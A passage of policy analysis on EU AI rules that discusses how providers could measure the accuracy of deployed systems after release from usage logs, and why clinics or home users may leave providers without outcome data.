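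This is a good argument against requiring a provider to test every use before release, but it is much weaker after release. A provider that runs a chatbot on its own servers can see what people ask, and OpenAI has shown that a company can compare its forecasts with failures in later use. The provider can find the common kinds of message, test any it missed, and reweight the rest, without having to test every kind equally.

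EU lawmakers have used similar reasoning in another part of the Omnibus, which bans some systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. The ban can cover a system that its provider never intended for this, if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the safeguards are inadequate. The preamble suggests that providers who keep control of a system, for instance through a website, could track cases of misuse. Lawmakers could extend that idea to accuracy by requiring these providers to publish a new figure when a large share of use falls outside the stated purpose.

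The reply applies to some providers more than others. If a clinic runs the assistant on its own computers, the clinic has the logs and the provider may see nothing. Privacy law can also limit what either keeps. Even complete logs usually lack the diagnosis, so a provider can measure the mix of cases but not the success rate. The clinic may have the diagnosis, and Article 26 requires it to monitor the system and inform the provider where relevant. When a parent uses the assistant at home, nobody has to tell the provider that the child turned out to have measles.
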